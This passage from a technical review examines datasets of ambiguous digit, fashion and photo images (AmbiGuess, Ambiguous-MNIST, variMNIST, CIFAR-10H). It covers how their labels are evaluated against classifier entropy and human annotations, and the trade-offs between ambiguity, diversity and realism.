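One AmbiGuess digit looks like an ordinary 0 with a faint slanted line inside. If the decoder for 0 and 1 often leaves such a line, a network could learn to return both classes whenever the line is there. High top-pair accuracy after mixed training therefore shows that the images contain some reliable trace of their two classes, but not that people can see the trace or that the label probabilities are right. On Ambiguous-MNIST, for example, Pavlovic and colleagues found that networks matched the ensemble's labels much better than they matched people's majority answers.

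Top-pair accuracy also ignores how large the probabilities are. An output of 0.98 for 3 and 0.01 for 8 counts as a match if every other class gets less than 0.01, even though almost all the probability is on 3. Entropy is useful here because it would be low for such an output.

### Why more entropy is not better

Natural logarithms give entropy in nats and base-2 logarithms give it in bits. An even split between two classes has an entropy of 0.69 nats, or 1 bit, the maximum for a label with two classes. The AmbiGuess test labels all have entropies between 0.95 and 1 bit, because their two probabilities differ by at most 0.25. A network that reproduced these labels exactly would have a mean entropy in the same range.

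The mean of 1.22 is above the limit whether it is measured in bits or nats, so the networks must have put some probability on digits other than the two in the label. Weiss and colleagues don't state which unit they used. The documentation of their toolkit Uncertainty Wizard, *uncertainty_wizard.quantifiers package*, specifies base 2 for a closely related measure, so bits are more likely. On average, at least 2.5% of the probability is on other digits if the figures are in bits, and at least 12% if they are in nats.

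The results for each architecture on the AmbiGuess digits show where the excess comes from:

| Network | Top-pair, mixed | Entropy, mixed | Top-pair, clean | Entropy, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional | 0.98 | 1.48 | 0.46 | 1.07 |
| Fully connected | 0.86 | 1.45 | 0.43 | 1.10 |
| DenseNet | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.20 | 0.31 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.21 | 0.43 |

After mixed training, the two deeper networks have almost exactly the entropy that the labels imply, which is another reason to think the unit is bits. The two simple networks raise the average to 1.22. For the small convolutional network, spreading only about 6.5% of the probability evenly over the other eight digits would give an entropy of 1.48 bits. This is still an error, because the label gives those digits a probability of zero.

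A high mean entropy therefore does not prove that a dataset is good. A network that returned 0.1 for each of the ten digits would have the maximum entropy, 3.32 bits, without having recognised anything. Weiss and colleagues still consider their dataset's higher mean entropy, 1.22 against 0.88 for Ambiguous-MNIST, the most striking part of the comparison, because Mukhoti and colleagues used softmax entropy to choose the Ambiguous-MNIST images.

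Some of AmbiGuess's lead in entropy comes from the simple networks. On the two deeper networks alone, the average is about 0.98 for AmbiGuess and 0.67 for Ambiguous-MNIST. The single-class labels on 37% of Ambiguous-MNIST also affect this comparison. If the digits with those labels had the same entropy as nominal digits, the other 63% would average about 1.05 on the deeper networks. The single-class digits probably have somewhat higher entropy than nominal digits, which would lower the 1.05, but it is still hard to conclude from these numbers that one generator makes more ambiguous digits than the other. AmbiGuess does avoid including a large share of images with unambiguous labels.

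A mean can also hide large errors in both directions. If a network had an entropy of 0 on half of the images and 2 bits on the other half, the mean would be 1 bit, which looks perfect. Comparing each output with its own label, for instance by KL divergence, would reveal these errors.

### Networks that have never seen a generated image

Clean-trained networks can't have learned patterns specific to the decoders' output, so they can be used to check whether the two classes are recognisable after training on ordinary images alone. With these networks, top-pair accuracy falls from 0.95 to 0.32 for digits and from 0.87 to 0.14 for fashion.

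The top-2 figures help explain what went wrong. If an image's two classes are about equally likely to be its reference class, an image with only one of them in the network's top two counts as correct about half the time. A top-2 accuracy of 0.64 and a top-pair accuracy of 0.32 then imply that the networks ranked both classes in their top two for about a third of the digits, exactly one for about 60%, and neither for the few others. They ranked neither class in their top two for roughly a fifth of the fashion images.

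The deeper networks did worst. Without mixed training, DenseNet found the right pair for only 20% of the digits, and its mean entropy was 0.31, about the same as if it had given two classes probabilities of 0.94 and 0.06. This is consistent with Mukhoti and colleagues' observation that softmax entropy can take any value on unfamiliar images. DenseNet's entropy was still about ten times as high as on nominal digits, so a supervisor could detect many of the ambiguous ones, but the outputs were very different from the labels.

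These failures have at least two possible causes. The images may be ambiguous but drawn in a style that the networks weren't trained on, or many may not contain two recognisable digits. Testing with networks can't distinguish between these causes, because mixed training would improve the results in both cases.

With clean training, top-2 accuracy on Ambiguous-MNIST falls much less, from 0.91 to 0.85. This smaller drop is not fair evidence against AmbiGuess, because MNIST classifiers supplied the labels for Ambiguous-MNIST, and other classifiers trained on MNIST should match those labels easily.

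### Testing a model that is already finished

Weiss and colleagues base their main results on mixed training, which means retraining the network before testing it. They consider the effect on accuracy negligible. Average accuracy on nominal digits fell from 97.42% to 96.98%, a small drop that still means about a sixth more errors. On fashion, it rose slightly, from 88.37% to 88.43%.

More seriously for anyone with a finished model, retraining changes the behaviour under test. DenseNet's entropy on the ambiguous digits triples after retraining. Suppose a company sells a digit reader and wants to know whether its supervisor would flag a digit halfway between 3 and 8. If the company first retrains the reader on AmbiGuess images, it will find out whether a network of that design can learn to recognise such digits from thousands of labelled examples, but the reader its customers already have might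 be as overconfident as the clean-trained DenseNet. Retraining also requires the original training data, and the company would have to repeat all its other tests before selling the new version.

The company could instead test the reader as it is. But then, according to the *mnist ambiguous* card, the images cause both epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty, so an alarm might be due to the generator's style. To check this, the company could also decode points from the centres of the two clusters, which should give clear digits in the same style. If the supervisor flags these as often as the blends, it is probably detecting the style. The comparison would be imperfect because the decoder had little training in the region between the clusters, so the blends may have flaws that the clear digits lack.

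### Does this bring the circularity back?

Weiss and colleagues kept uncertainty measures out of their generator but used softmax entropy to evaluate the images it produced. This avoids the circularity they had objected to, because a poor measure used only for evaluation can misdescribe a dataset but doesn't change which images are in it. In the invented example with ten digits, measure A distorted the test because the makers threw away the ambiguous digits that scored low on it. If they had kept all six ambiguous digits and reported a mean score of 0.475 on A, the test would still have shown B to be the better supervisor.

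This holds only as long as nobody uses the mean entropy to decide how to generate the images or which dataset to use. If researchers kept adjusting the autoencoders until the mean entropy looked high enough, they would be selecting images by entropy. Preferring AmbiGuess to Ambiguous-MNIST because networks have higher softmax entropy on it also gives an advantage to supervisors that use softmax entropy, just as picking individual images by entropy would.

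Weiss and colleagues also used the same four architectures, again trained on mixed data, in their later comparison of supervisors. Mean softmax entropy in the check was 1.22 on ambiguous digits and 0.15 on nominal ones, so softmax entropy was likely to do well in that comparison. Its success there is therefore not separate evidence that the images are ambiguous.

### Three hundred images by eye

None of the four measurements can show whether a blend still looks like a digit, so Weiss and colleagues inspected 300 randomly selected test images from each dataset. This sample was fairer than the 300 MNIST digits they had examined earlier, which they had ranked by softmax entropy.

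They found that AmbiGuess usually combines features of both digits where the shapes allow it. In two of their good examples, an 8 merges with a 3 in one and with a 2 in the other. In another, the decoder added only the horizontal bar of a 7 to a 0, and both digits are clearly visible. They judged only a few images to be clearly unambiguous or invalid, including the 0 with the faint line. The faint blend of 1 and 4 was a borderline case.

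The fashion images were harder to judge, because most pairs of clothing classes can't be realistically ambiguous. Weiss and colleagues therefore asked whether a person would hesitate over the image, even if no such item could exist. Most of the images are overlays of two items. In one of the better images, the tip of a shoe and the lower corners of a bag have almost disappeared, leaving a shape that resembles both. In some worse ones, a single item dominates, such as an ankle boot that most people would recognise at once. A network with mixed training might still predict the right two classes for that boot by detecting what remains of the other item.

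Weiss and colleagues reviewed their own generator's output but don't report how many of the 300 images they rejected. With that count, readers could estimate how much of the test set is bad, at least by the reviewers' own standards. If they had rejected 15 of the 300 digits, for example, the estimate would be 5%, give or take 2.5 percentage points.

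## Whether people agree with the labels

Weiss and colleagues inspected the AmbiGuess images themselves, so it is unknown whether people who did not build the generator would also see two digits in them. Pavlovic and colleagues asked outside annotators to read digits from Ambiguous-MNIST. The annotators' majority answer differed from the classifier ensemble's label on about a third of the digits. Other researchers have collected human answers for digits made with a diffusion model, for small photographs and for mixtures of two photographs.

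### Why people are the standard for digits

Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) conclude in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* that researchers have to rely on people for a good estimate of an image's correct label probabilities, because nobody can look those probabilities up.

The case is strongest for digits, because people invented them for other people to read. It is weaker when the class is a fact that people may not know. Hockerts, Stewart and colleagues (2026), in *Camera trap classification with deep learning under ground truth uncertainty*, used wildlife photographs from Kenya and Tanzania that volunteers had sorted by species, some with long experience and some with none. If half the volunteers label a Grant's gazelle as an impala, another antelope, they may not know the difference, and an expert could identify the animal with confidence from the same photograph.

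Experts can also disagree because they lack knowledge. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (Tao, Luo and colleagues, 2026) treats disagreement among dermatologists about a skin lesion as uncertainty inherent in the image, but some of it could come from visual signs that dermatologists haven't yet learned to use.

Even with digits, people's answers contain errors. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026), a statistical framework for human labelling, separates disagreements where people believe different answers are correct from those where they express their beliefs unreliably. The two are hard to tell apart in practice. In *The Confusion is Real* (2026), participants saw some images twice and labelled 17% of the repeats differently. They identified at most two slips per 100 images in their own answers, so most of the changes were probably not careless clicks. The same person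 can apparently see an ambiguous image differently on different days.

Annotators can also agree out of habit, so a unanimous label doesn't prove that an image is clear. *Monte Carlo conformal prediction for quantifying uncertainty in radio galaxy classification* (2026) reports that annotators labelled faint or noisy sources systematically, often giving them all the same class even though they were unsure.

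### From "yes", "no" and "unsure" to a label

Pavlovic and colleagues collected answers for 5,530 digits, about 3,000 from MNIST and 2,500 from Ambiguous-MNIST. Most digits had five to seven annotators, and the average was six. The number of annotators is 480 in the paper's main text but 160 in an appendix. The 480 figure fits the data, because 480 people with about 70 digits each would produce 33,600 annotations, and the paper's counts add up to 33,594. The 160 figure may be the number per country, since the annotators came from three countries (France, Germany and the United States).

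Pavlovic and colleagues asked annotators to answer "yes", "no" or "unsure" for each digit separately, because people who can tick several options tend to stop at the first plausible one, and because people are bad at estimating probabilities as numbers. They also asked each annotator to identify three clear digits, and excluded anyone who got one wrong.

A "yes" counts as 1 and an "unsure" as 0.5. Each annotator's values are then scaled to add up to 1, and the label is the average over annotators. Here is an invented example with six annotators:

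| Annotator | Answers other than "no" | Share for 3 | Share for 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | Yes to 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | Yes to 3, unsure about 8 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 5 | Unsure about 3 and 8 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 6 | Yes to 8 | 0 | 1 |
| Label | | 0.69 | 0.31 |

Pavlovic and colleagues also made a version in which "unsure" counts as much as "yes". In the example, that label would be 0.67 and 0.33.

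The scaling can remove doubt from the label. An annotator who is unsure about 3 and rejects every other digit contributes a full vote for 3, the same as one who is certain. Pavlovic and colleagues therefore also recorded, for each image, the share of annotators who chose "unsure" at least once.

### How much six answers can tell

With only a few answers per image, chance has a large effect on the label. If a share $p$ of all people would read an image as a 3, and $n$ of them each give one answer, the standard error of the observed share is

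$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For a digit that people are equally likely to give either of two labels, the share choosing one label has a standard error of 0.20 with 6 answers and 0.07 with 50. Six people split three to three on such a digit only 31% of the time. A four-to-two split already puts the two labels' shares 0.33 apart, which is over the AmbiGuess test limit of 0.25. Applying that limit to labels from six people would therefore reject 69% of these evenly ambiguous digits, compared with about 6% with 50 answers each.

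Having only a few answers per image also makes images look less ambiguous than they are. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) addresses this bias in estimates of entropy. For a 50/50 digit, the correct entropy is 0.69, but the entropy computed from six answers averages 0.60. Adding more digits doesn't help, because the estimate for each one is too low on average.

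Other uses need fewer answers. Tao and colleagues corrected networks' confidence with a single number fitted to a whole dataset. One random answer per image worked as well as the full distribution of answers, because the errors average out over many images. Pavlovic and colleagues found that six answers per image were enough to improve training. But deciding whether people are split almost evenly on a particular digit takes many more.

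*Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) tests how many annotators each item needs. It starts with 100 annotators per item, builds labels from random subsets of 3 to 100 of them, and measures how much of the benefit remains. A small pilot of this kind would be useful before labelling a whole test set.

### A third of the labels changed

The annotators disagreed much more about Ambiguous-MNIST than about MNIST:

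| | MNIST | Ambiguous-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Digits with any disagreement | 39.6% | 80.5% |
| Digits whose majority answer differs from the original label | About 3% | About 33% |
| Average share of annotators who were unsure at least once | 14% | 42% |

Pavlovic and colleagues picked a mix of easy, ambiguous and hard digits from each dataset, so these figures don't apply to the full datasets.

The 80.5% figure suggests that many of the digits in Ambiguous-MNIST are ambiguous to people. Annotators also tended to take longer over digits with more evenly spread labels, so the disagreement probably wasn't mostly due to carelessness.

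The 33% counts against the labels, but less than it first appears to. Suppose the ensemble correctly labels a digit 0.6 for 3 and 0.4 for 8, and six people each give one answer. The 8 wins outright 18% of the time and ties 28% of the time. If a coin toss settles the ties, the majority answer will be 8 for 32% of such digits, even though the label is correct. For a digit labelled 0.9 and 0.1, the less likely digit wins less than 1% of the time. Ambiguous-MNIST has digits of both kinds, so chance probably explains part of the 33%, but not all of it.

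Digits on which all annotators agreed provide better evidence. After training on people's answers, LeNet, a small convolutional network, matched the annotators' answer on 96% of these digits in the test set but matched the ensemble's label on only 80%. The two sets of labels must therefore differ on at least 16% of these test digits, though this figure is rough because there were fewer than a hundred of them. Near-ties are unlikely to explain the difference, because six people would all agree on a 50/50 digit only 3% of the time.

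Pavlovic and colleagues trained three small networks on each kind of label. These are LeNet's results:

| Training labels | Disputed digits, scored against the ensemble | Disputed digits, scored against people | Unanimous digits, scored against people |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the ensemble | 88% | 56% | 78% |
| From people | 59% | 65% | 96% |

Much of the fall from 88% to 56% on disputed digits happens because a majority of six is unstable on such digits. Even the network trained on people's answers reached only 65% on them. Comparing the two rows is fairer, and it shows that LeNet scored 9 points lower on disputed digits and 19 points lower on unanimous ones when trained on the ensemble's labels instead of people's.

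Pavlovic and colleagues also checked whether networks were less confident on digits that made people unsure. They used the Spearman correlation between the network's confidence and people's uncertainty, which is 1 if both rank the digits in the same order, −1 if the orders are reversed and around 0 if they are unrelated. A strongly negative value is therefore good. For a network with two hidden layers, the correlation was −0.10 after training on the ensemble's labels, −0.38 after training on people's majority answers and −0.72 after training on the full distributions of their answers.

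These correlations are for images that the networks had trained on, so they mostly show how well each set of labels reflects human doubt, not whether a network would recognise doubtful digits it had never seen. Human labels also had the advantage on new disputed digits, where the KL divergence between people's labels and LeNet's outputs was 0.48 after training on people's labels and 1.61 after training on the ensemble's.

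Pavlovic and colleagues caution that they used only simple digits and small networks, and that a better method of generating labels might come closer to human judgement. Their way of combining answers also does not account for some people saying "unsure" more readily than others. They found no notable differences between the three countries, but all three are Western, and people elsewhere may have learned to write digits differently.

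### Why AmbiGuess was not part of the study

Pavlovic and colleagues considered annotating AmbiGuess images but decided against it. They found that most of the images combine about half the pixels of one digit with half of another, and don't resemble naturally ambiguous handwriting. Their experiment beyond digits used CIFAR-S, a set of small photographs with human probability estimates. Their 33% is therefore not evidence for or against the labels from the AmbiGuess discriminator.

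Their verdict on the images seems to conflict with that of Weiss and colleagues, who judged only a few digits to be clearly unambiguous or invalid. But Weiss and colleagues could have accepted a blend because both digits are visible in it, even if it doesn't look like anything a person would write.

A small study could fill this gap. Having 50 people label each of 300 random AmbiGuess test digits would give 15,000 annotations, fewer than half as many as Pavlovic and colleagues collected. That would be enough to compare the discriminator's probabilities with people's answers to within about 0.07 per digit, and to count how many digits people reject altogether.

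### variMNIST: images from classifiers, labels from people

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, set out to make digits that different people read differently. They trained a diffusion model on MNIST. Such a model starts from random noise and removes it in small steps until an image appears. After each step, Wei and colleagues used classifiers to push the image towards a boundary between two digits:

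$$x_{t-1} = D(x_t) - \gamma\,\nabla \ell\big(f(x_t), y\big)$$

Here $D$ removes some of the noise from the image $x_t$, $\ell$ measures how far the output of classifier $f$ is from a target $y$, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the push. They used two kinds of target:

- In uncertainty guidance, one classifier should give each of two digits, such as 3 and 7, a probability of 0.5.
- In controversial guidance, one classifier should be confident that the image is a 3 and another should be confident that it is a 7.

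To avoid shapes that aren't digits, they first asked people whether each of 20,000 generated images was a digit. They trained a network to predict the answers, and its scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.80 with people's. They used this network to help guide the generation and filter the results. They also filtered images by the classifiers' probabilities. For uncertainty guidance, the two highest probabilities both had to exceed 0.4, and for controversial guidance, each classifier had to give its intended digit a probability above 0.9.

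In the main experiment, 400 participants each saw 500 images and chose one digit from 0 to 9 for every image. Wei and colleagues excluded 154 participants for getting fewer than 70% of the ten control images right. This left 246 participants and 116,715 trials on 19,943 images, or about six answers per image.

The exclusion of 39% of participants suggests that many people weren't paying attention, and ten control images are too few to identify all of them. Someone who guesses at random on a fifth of the images would still pass about nine times in ten. For comparison, Peterson and colleagues excluded only 14 of their 2,571 participants, with a cut-off of 75%.

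Wei and colleagues sorted the images by how people's answers compared with the two target digits:

| Outcome | Share of answers for the two targets together | Share for the less popular target |
|---|---|---|
| Success | At least 80% | At least 10% |
| Bias | At least 80% | Below 10% |
| Failure | Below 80% | Any |

Nearly 80% of the images were classed as either success or bias, so people mostly saw at least one of the intended digits. The success rate depended heavily on the pair of digits. It was above 35% for 1 and 7, 1 and 2, and 4 and 9, but below 3% for 1 and 8, 2 and 9, and 7 and 8.

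Each image got only six answers, so one person's answer is 17% of the total, which is enough for the image to count as a success. A digit that five people read as a 3 and one as a 7 therefore counts, even if the 7 was a careless click. A label of 0.83 and 0.17 would also be far too uneven for the AmbiGuess test set. Carelessness can't explain all the disagreement, though, because people took longer over the images they disagreed on more (a Spearman correlation of 0.55).

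Wei and colleagues then compared the entropy of people's answers with the softmax entropy of their classifiers. For a small VGG-type convolutional network, the Spearman correlation was 0.08 before fine-tuning and 0.74 after fine-tuning on a mixture of MNIST and variMNIST with people's answers. That is a high correlation for so few answers per image. It means that a network can largely predict from the pixels which digits people will disagree about, so most of the disagreement isn't random.

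The 0.08 is harder to interpret, because this network was one of the five classifiers that guided the generation, and it helped make 6,000 of the 20,000 images. The filter required the network to be uncertain between two digits on 2,000 of those images and to have confidence above 0.9 on the other 4,000. So the filter largely fixed the network's entropy on these images, regardless of what people saw in them. One would expect a low correlation after such a selection, even if the network's entropy tracked human doubt fairly well on other digits.

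The variMNIST labels are independent of models, because people supplied all of them without seeing any network's output, but the choice of images depends on models. If people read a shape as a 3 or an 8 but all five classifiers confidently classify it as a 3, it can't pass either filter for that pair, so it will be missing from the dataset. The selection also favours softmax entropy, through uncertainty guidance, and mutual information, through controversial guidance. The dataset is therefore better suited to checking a network's probabilities against people's than to ranking supervisors.

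variMNIST also shows that a label depends on who gives the answers. When Wei and colleagues fine-tuned a separate network for each participant, its accuracy at predicting that person's answers rose by about 5 percentage points on average and improved for 241 of the 246 participants. The participants also fell into eight groups with similar habits. A different mix of people would thus have produced somewhat different labels, even with thousands of answers per image.

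### Photographs with fifty answers each

CIFAR-10H covers the entire test set of an existing dataset, CIFAR-10, so its images were not selected by a network. Peterson and colleagues collected 511,400 answers for the 10,000 photographs of animals and vehicles, about 51 for each, so the standard error of a label is at most about 0.07. They chose CIFAR-10 partly because its photographs are only 32 by 32 pixels, and people disagree more often about such images than about sharp ones.

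The drawback is that people were close to evenly split on few of the photographs. *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* reports the photographs' average entropy as 0.075 on a scale from 0 to 1. On that scale, an even split between two of the ten classes scores 0.30, and a single dissenting vote out of 51 scores 0.04.

The same paper compares the human answers with the predictions of eight networks. On 50.4% of the photographs, all eight networks agreed while people did not. A large gap is to be expected, because 51 people are much less likely to be unanimous than eight networks. If each person made a mistake on 2% of photographs, 64% of clear photographs would have at least one dissenting answer, which is close to the 64.4% of photographs on which people actually disagreed. The correlation between human disagreement and each network's softmax entropy is more informative, because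 it takes the amount of disagreement into account. It ranged from 0.24 to 0.35.

*Uncertainty Estimation by Human Perception versus Neural Models* (2025) reports a similarly weak relationship on CIFAR-10H, with correlations of at most 0.24 for several uncertainty measures. Random variation in the votes lowers these correlations, especially where photographs differ by only one or two votes, so the true relationship is probably a little stronger.

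Researchers can use CIFAR-10H for training or for testing. Peterson and colleagues trained networks on its human labels and found that this improved accuracy on other photographs, from 49.4% to 51.4% on the set least like CIFAR-10. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) trains networks on ordinary CIFAR-10 labels and uses CIFAR-10H only for testing. This approach is better for finding out whether a network picks up human uncertainty without being trained on it.

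Reducing people's answers to a majority vote would discard the ambiguity that the labels are meant to record. Tao and colleagues show the effect with a synthetic dataset, in part of which the correct label is always 0.7 for one class and 0.3 for another, so the first class wins every vote. They adjusted a network's confidence with temperature scaling, a standard method that divides the raw scores by a single number before the softmax. Fitting this number to the majority votes reduced the calibration error measured against the votes from 3.25% to 1.11%. However, the error measured against the correct probabilities rose from 6.26% to 9.64%, because the network became more confident about images on which it should have been less confident.

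### Half bird, half cat

Researchers can also use human answers to test labels calculated by a formula. Mixup is a training method that blends two photographs pixel by pixel and blends their labels in the same proportion, so a picture made from equal parts of a bird and a cat gets a label of 0.5 for each. In *Human-in-the-Loop Mixup*, Collins, Bhatt and colleagues (2022) showed 81 people such blends of CIFAR-10 photographs, told them which two classes each blend contained, and asked for the proportions.

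For blends made in equal parts, the typical answer was close to 50/50, but answers for individual pictures could be very different:

| Blend | Proportions in the recipe | Average human answer |
|---|---|---|
| Bird and cat | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.99 and 0.01 |
| Automobile and bird | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.87 and 0.13 |
| Dog and airplane | 0.25 and 0.75 | 0.42 and 0.58 |

A recipe's labels can therefore be right on average but badly wrong for a particular image, and checking only the average would miss this. A supervisor that gave the bird and cat picture a low score would then appear to have failed, even though its score matched people's judgement.

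Collins and colleagues also asked 70 other people to pick the blend that looked most like an even mixture. For 101 of 249 pairs of photographs, people's choice was at least 0.15 away from the true midpoint in at least one version of the task. Only 9 pairs showed such a shift in every version, so many of the other shifts are probably due to how the task was set up or to chance differences between participants.

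As the proportions of the two blended photographs changed, people's answers followed an S-shaped curve, changing slowly near either photograph and quickly in the middle. The exact label formula for two clusters in AmbiGuess has the same general shape, but its steepness depends on the distance chosen between the clusters. Pixel blends of photographs are too different from decoded digits to use for setting the steepness. Asking people to label digits from several points along the path between two clusters would give a curve to fit the formula to, and would show whether one curve works for all 45 pairs.

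## What is traded between ambiguity, diversity and realism

A set of test images can be highly ambiguous and still make a poor test. Ten thousand copies of the same perfect blend of 3 and 8 would have no diversity, and ten thousand different smudges would have no realism, because the smudges would not look like anything a person might write. Generators usually gain ambiguity by giving up some diversity, some realism or both.

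The simplest way to measure diversity is to count how many images are duplicates and how many of the possible class pairs appear. To measure finer differences, researchers run the images through a trained network and compare the features it computes. LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) measures the distance between two images this way, and its average over all pairs gives a single score for the set. Coverage is the share of real images that have a generated image nearby in feature space.

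The usual measure of realism, the Fréchet inception distance (FID), also compares features. If the features of the real images have mean $\mu_r$ and covariance $\Sigma_r$, and those of the generated images have $\mu_g$ and $\Sigma_g$, then

$$\mathrm{FID} = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_g \rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big)$$

A lower FID is better. FID reflects diversity as well as realism, so ten thousand copies of one flawless photograph would score badly. It is also a poor measure for ambiguous images, because nearly all real digits are clear. Even perfectly natural ambiguous digits would differ from them on average and get a worse score.

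Human ratings avoid this problem. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (2024) asks several independent assessors whether each image is valid, meaning that people recognise it as the kind of thing the classifier handles, and, separately, whether it still shows the intended class. Only the validity question applies directly to ambiguous images, because they have no single intended class.

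### More valid images, less variety

Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, measured validity and diversity in the same experiment. They used StyleGAN2, a network that turns random codes into images, and a technique called truncation, which pulls each code $w$ towards the average code $\bar{w}$:

$$w' = \bar{w} + \psi\,(w - \bar{w})$$

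Setting $\psi = 1$ leaves the code unchanged, and lower values give more typical images. Codes from two classes were mixed until a classifier changed its answer, and people then judged whether the resulting images were valid. Each validity figure is the share of 25 images judged valid, and the diversity score is the average LPIPS distance among the valid ones.

| Images | Valid, no truncation | Diversity, no truncation | Valid, $\psi = 0.6$ | Diversity, $\psi = 0.6$ |
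|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 44% | 0.194 | 80% | 0.152 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 92% | 0.240 | 96% | 0.166 |
| CIFAR-10 | 52% | 0.424 | 68% | 0.383 |

Validity rose and diversity fell on all three datasets. Only the rise in validity on MNIST is clearly more than chance, and the rise on Fashion-MNIST comes from a single image. Validity and diversity didn't always move in opposite directions. In an adaptive version, Merabishvili and colleagues lowered $\psi$ gradually until a code gave an acceptable image. On MNIST, 60% of the resulting images were valid and diversity was 0.252, both higher than without truncation, but on Fashion-MNIST both were lower.

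Their images depend on the tested classifier, but truncation doesn't require a classifier. The height of the rectangle from which AmbiGuess takes its codes is a similar setting. Reducing it from five to two standard deviations above and below the cluster centres would probably remove some of the failed blends and some of the variety.

### From 45 pairs to 499,500

AmbiGuess gets part of its diversity from training separate autoencoders for every pair of classes, which becomes expensive as the number of classes grows. With $k$ classes there are $k(k-1)/2$ pairs:

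| Classes | Pairs | Autoencoders at 20 per pair |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 900 |
| 20 | 190 | 3,800 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 99,000 |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 9,990,000 |

The number of pairs grows quadratically with the number of classes, not exponentially as Weiss and colleagues write. Doubling the number of classes roughly quadruples the number of pairs. Under exponential growth, each additional class would multiply the number of pairs by the same factor, but going from 1,000 to 1,001 classes adds only 0.2%.

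The computation needed for training grows more slowly than one might expect from the number of autoencoders, because each trains on only two classes. With one autoencoder per pair of classes, each training image is used by $k-1$ autoencoders, so an epoch for all of them takes as much data as 9 passes through a ten-class dataset or 999 passes through a thousand-class one. The size of the test set is also a problem, because a thousand-class version would need 111 million images to keep about 222 per pair, as in a 10,000-image test set with ten classes.

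Weiss and colleagues reply that nobody needs every pair of classes. In their example of a self-driving car classifying the vehicles around it, a vehicle that could be a pick-up or an SUV is realistic, but one that could be an SUV or a bicycle is hard to imagine. They would therefore train autoencoders only for pairs that people could plausibly confuse.

Choosing the class pairs by hand is sensible, but the test then depends on what its makers can imagine. At night, a single distant headlight could belong to a motorcycle or to a car with a broken lamp. Someone who thinks of vehicles in daylight would probably leave that pair out, so the test would miss a supervisor's failure on it. Choosing the pairs that an existing classifier confuses would make the test depend on a model again. Human votes are a better guide where they exist, as for CIFAR-10.

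AmbiGuess may also handle plausible pairs worst. Pick-ups and SUVs, for example, look so alike that perhaps few autoencoders trained on the pair would pass its 90% check on the discriminator.

A single generator for all classes would remove the need to train a separate model for each pair. *Sphere Encoder 2* (2026) presents one for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, at a resolution of 512 by 512 pixels. The network represents each class by a list of numbers called an embedding. To blend two classes, it keeps the random part of the input fixed and moves from one embedding to the other along an arc. The published examples range from similar classes to very different ones. One network can attempt all 499,500 pairs, but the position on the arc isn't a label probability. The method also has nothing to keep a third class off the path, whereas AmbiGuess does this by training on only two classes.

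### Copies within and between the splits

More images do not always mean more diversity. Of the 12,000 images in Ambiguous-MNIST, 1,392 (11.6%) are duplicates. Using the same check, Pavlovic and colleagues found none among the 70,000 images of MNIST and 126 among the 7,600 of ARDIS, a set of digits from Swedish historical documents. They did not look for near-duplicates, so the share of Ambiguous-MNIST that adds little or nothing new is probably higher than 11.6%.

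Two random mixtures of codes should almost never decode to exactly the same pixels. The duplicates therefore probably arose later, perhaps because Mukhoti and colleagues drew some images more than once when they selected digits by class and entropy. If so, removing the copies fixes the problem, and the VAE could perhaps produce much more variety than the released files contain.

Duplicates do more damage when one copy is in the training set and another is in the test set. Pavlovic and colleagues found such leakage in three of the four datasets they considered: ARDIS, Ambiguous-MNIST and AmbiGuess. A network can memorise the label of a leaked image, so its probabilities may look better calibrated on leaked digits than they would on new ones. For AmbiGuess, the likely cause is the loading script, which supplies the test file as training data, rather than a lack of variety in the generator's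 images.

The images in AmbiGuess vary less in how ambiguous they are. Pavlovic and colleagues found that the higher of the two label probabilities was typically around 0.55 in AmbiGuess, while the labels in Ambiguous-MNIST covered a wider range. The range in AmbiGuess is narrower because Weiss and colleagues limited the gap between the two probabilities. As a result, testers can't use these images to check whether a supervisor's score falls gradually as a digit becomes clearer.

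### Half shoe, half bag

Weiss and colleagues acknowledge that realistic ambiguity is impossible between most classes of Fashion-MNIST. Five of its ten classes are upper-body garments (T-shirt, pullover, dress, coat and shirt), three are footwear (sandal, sneaker and ankle boot), and the other two are trousers and bags. If only classes within the same group can be confused, realistic ambiguity is plausible for 13 of the 45 pairs, 10 among the garments and 3 among the footwear. For the other 32, such as sandal and coat, the generator usually has to overlay two items.

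There is a reasonable case for testing with overlays. A supervisor should raise an alarm whenever there are good reasons to label an image in two ways, however the image was made. Overlays also occur outside the laboratory, for example when a shop window reflects one item in front of another. If a network was trained on thousands of overlays with split labels, as those of Weiss and colleagues were, a confident answer for a new overlay means that the network failed to learn something its training data covered.

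The first objection to overlaying two images is that the label may not fit the result. A label of 0.5 shoe and 0.5 bag means that the image shows one item and it is uncertain which. An overlay of a shoe and a bag shows both, so the best answer may be "both", or "neither" if neither item is clear.

Overlays may also be too easy, because a network could learn to split its probability whenever it detects the faint outlines that many of them contain. It might then do well on overlays of sandals and coats but badly on a garment that could be either a coat or a pullover.

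The objection about "both" seems more serious, since more training or a better network can't resolve it. Overlays are still useful for checking whether a network can learn split labels. Researchers could score the 13 plausible pairs and the other 32 separately to find out whether the results hold for plausible cases. This would not require new data, because the released labels already include the two classes for each image.

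### Why realistic images are rarely ambiguous

One could instead draw realistic images at random and keep the ambiguous ones. Normalizing flows give exact label probabilities for the images they generate, so we can calculate how many of those images can be ambiguous. Even the best classifier is wrong half the time on images labelled 0.5 and 0.5. If a share $f$ of all images are like this, they alone contribute $0.5f$ to the Bayes error, the lowest error rate that any classifier can reach. The flows that Khorasani and colleagues trained on animal faces have a Bayes error of 0.23%, so at most 0.46% of their images can have evenly split labels.

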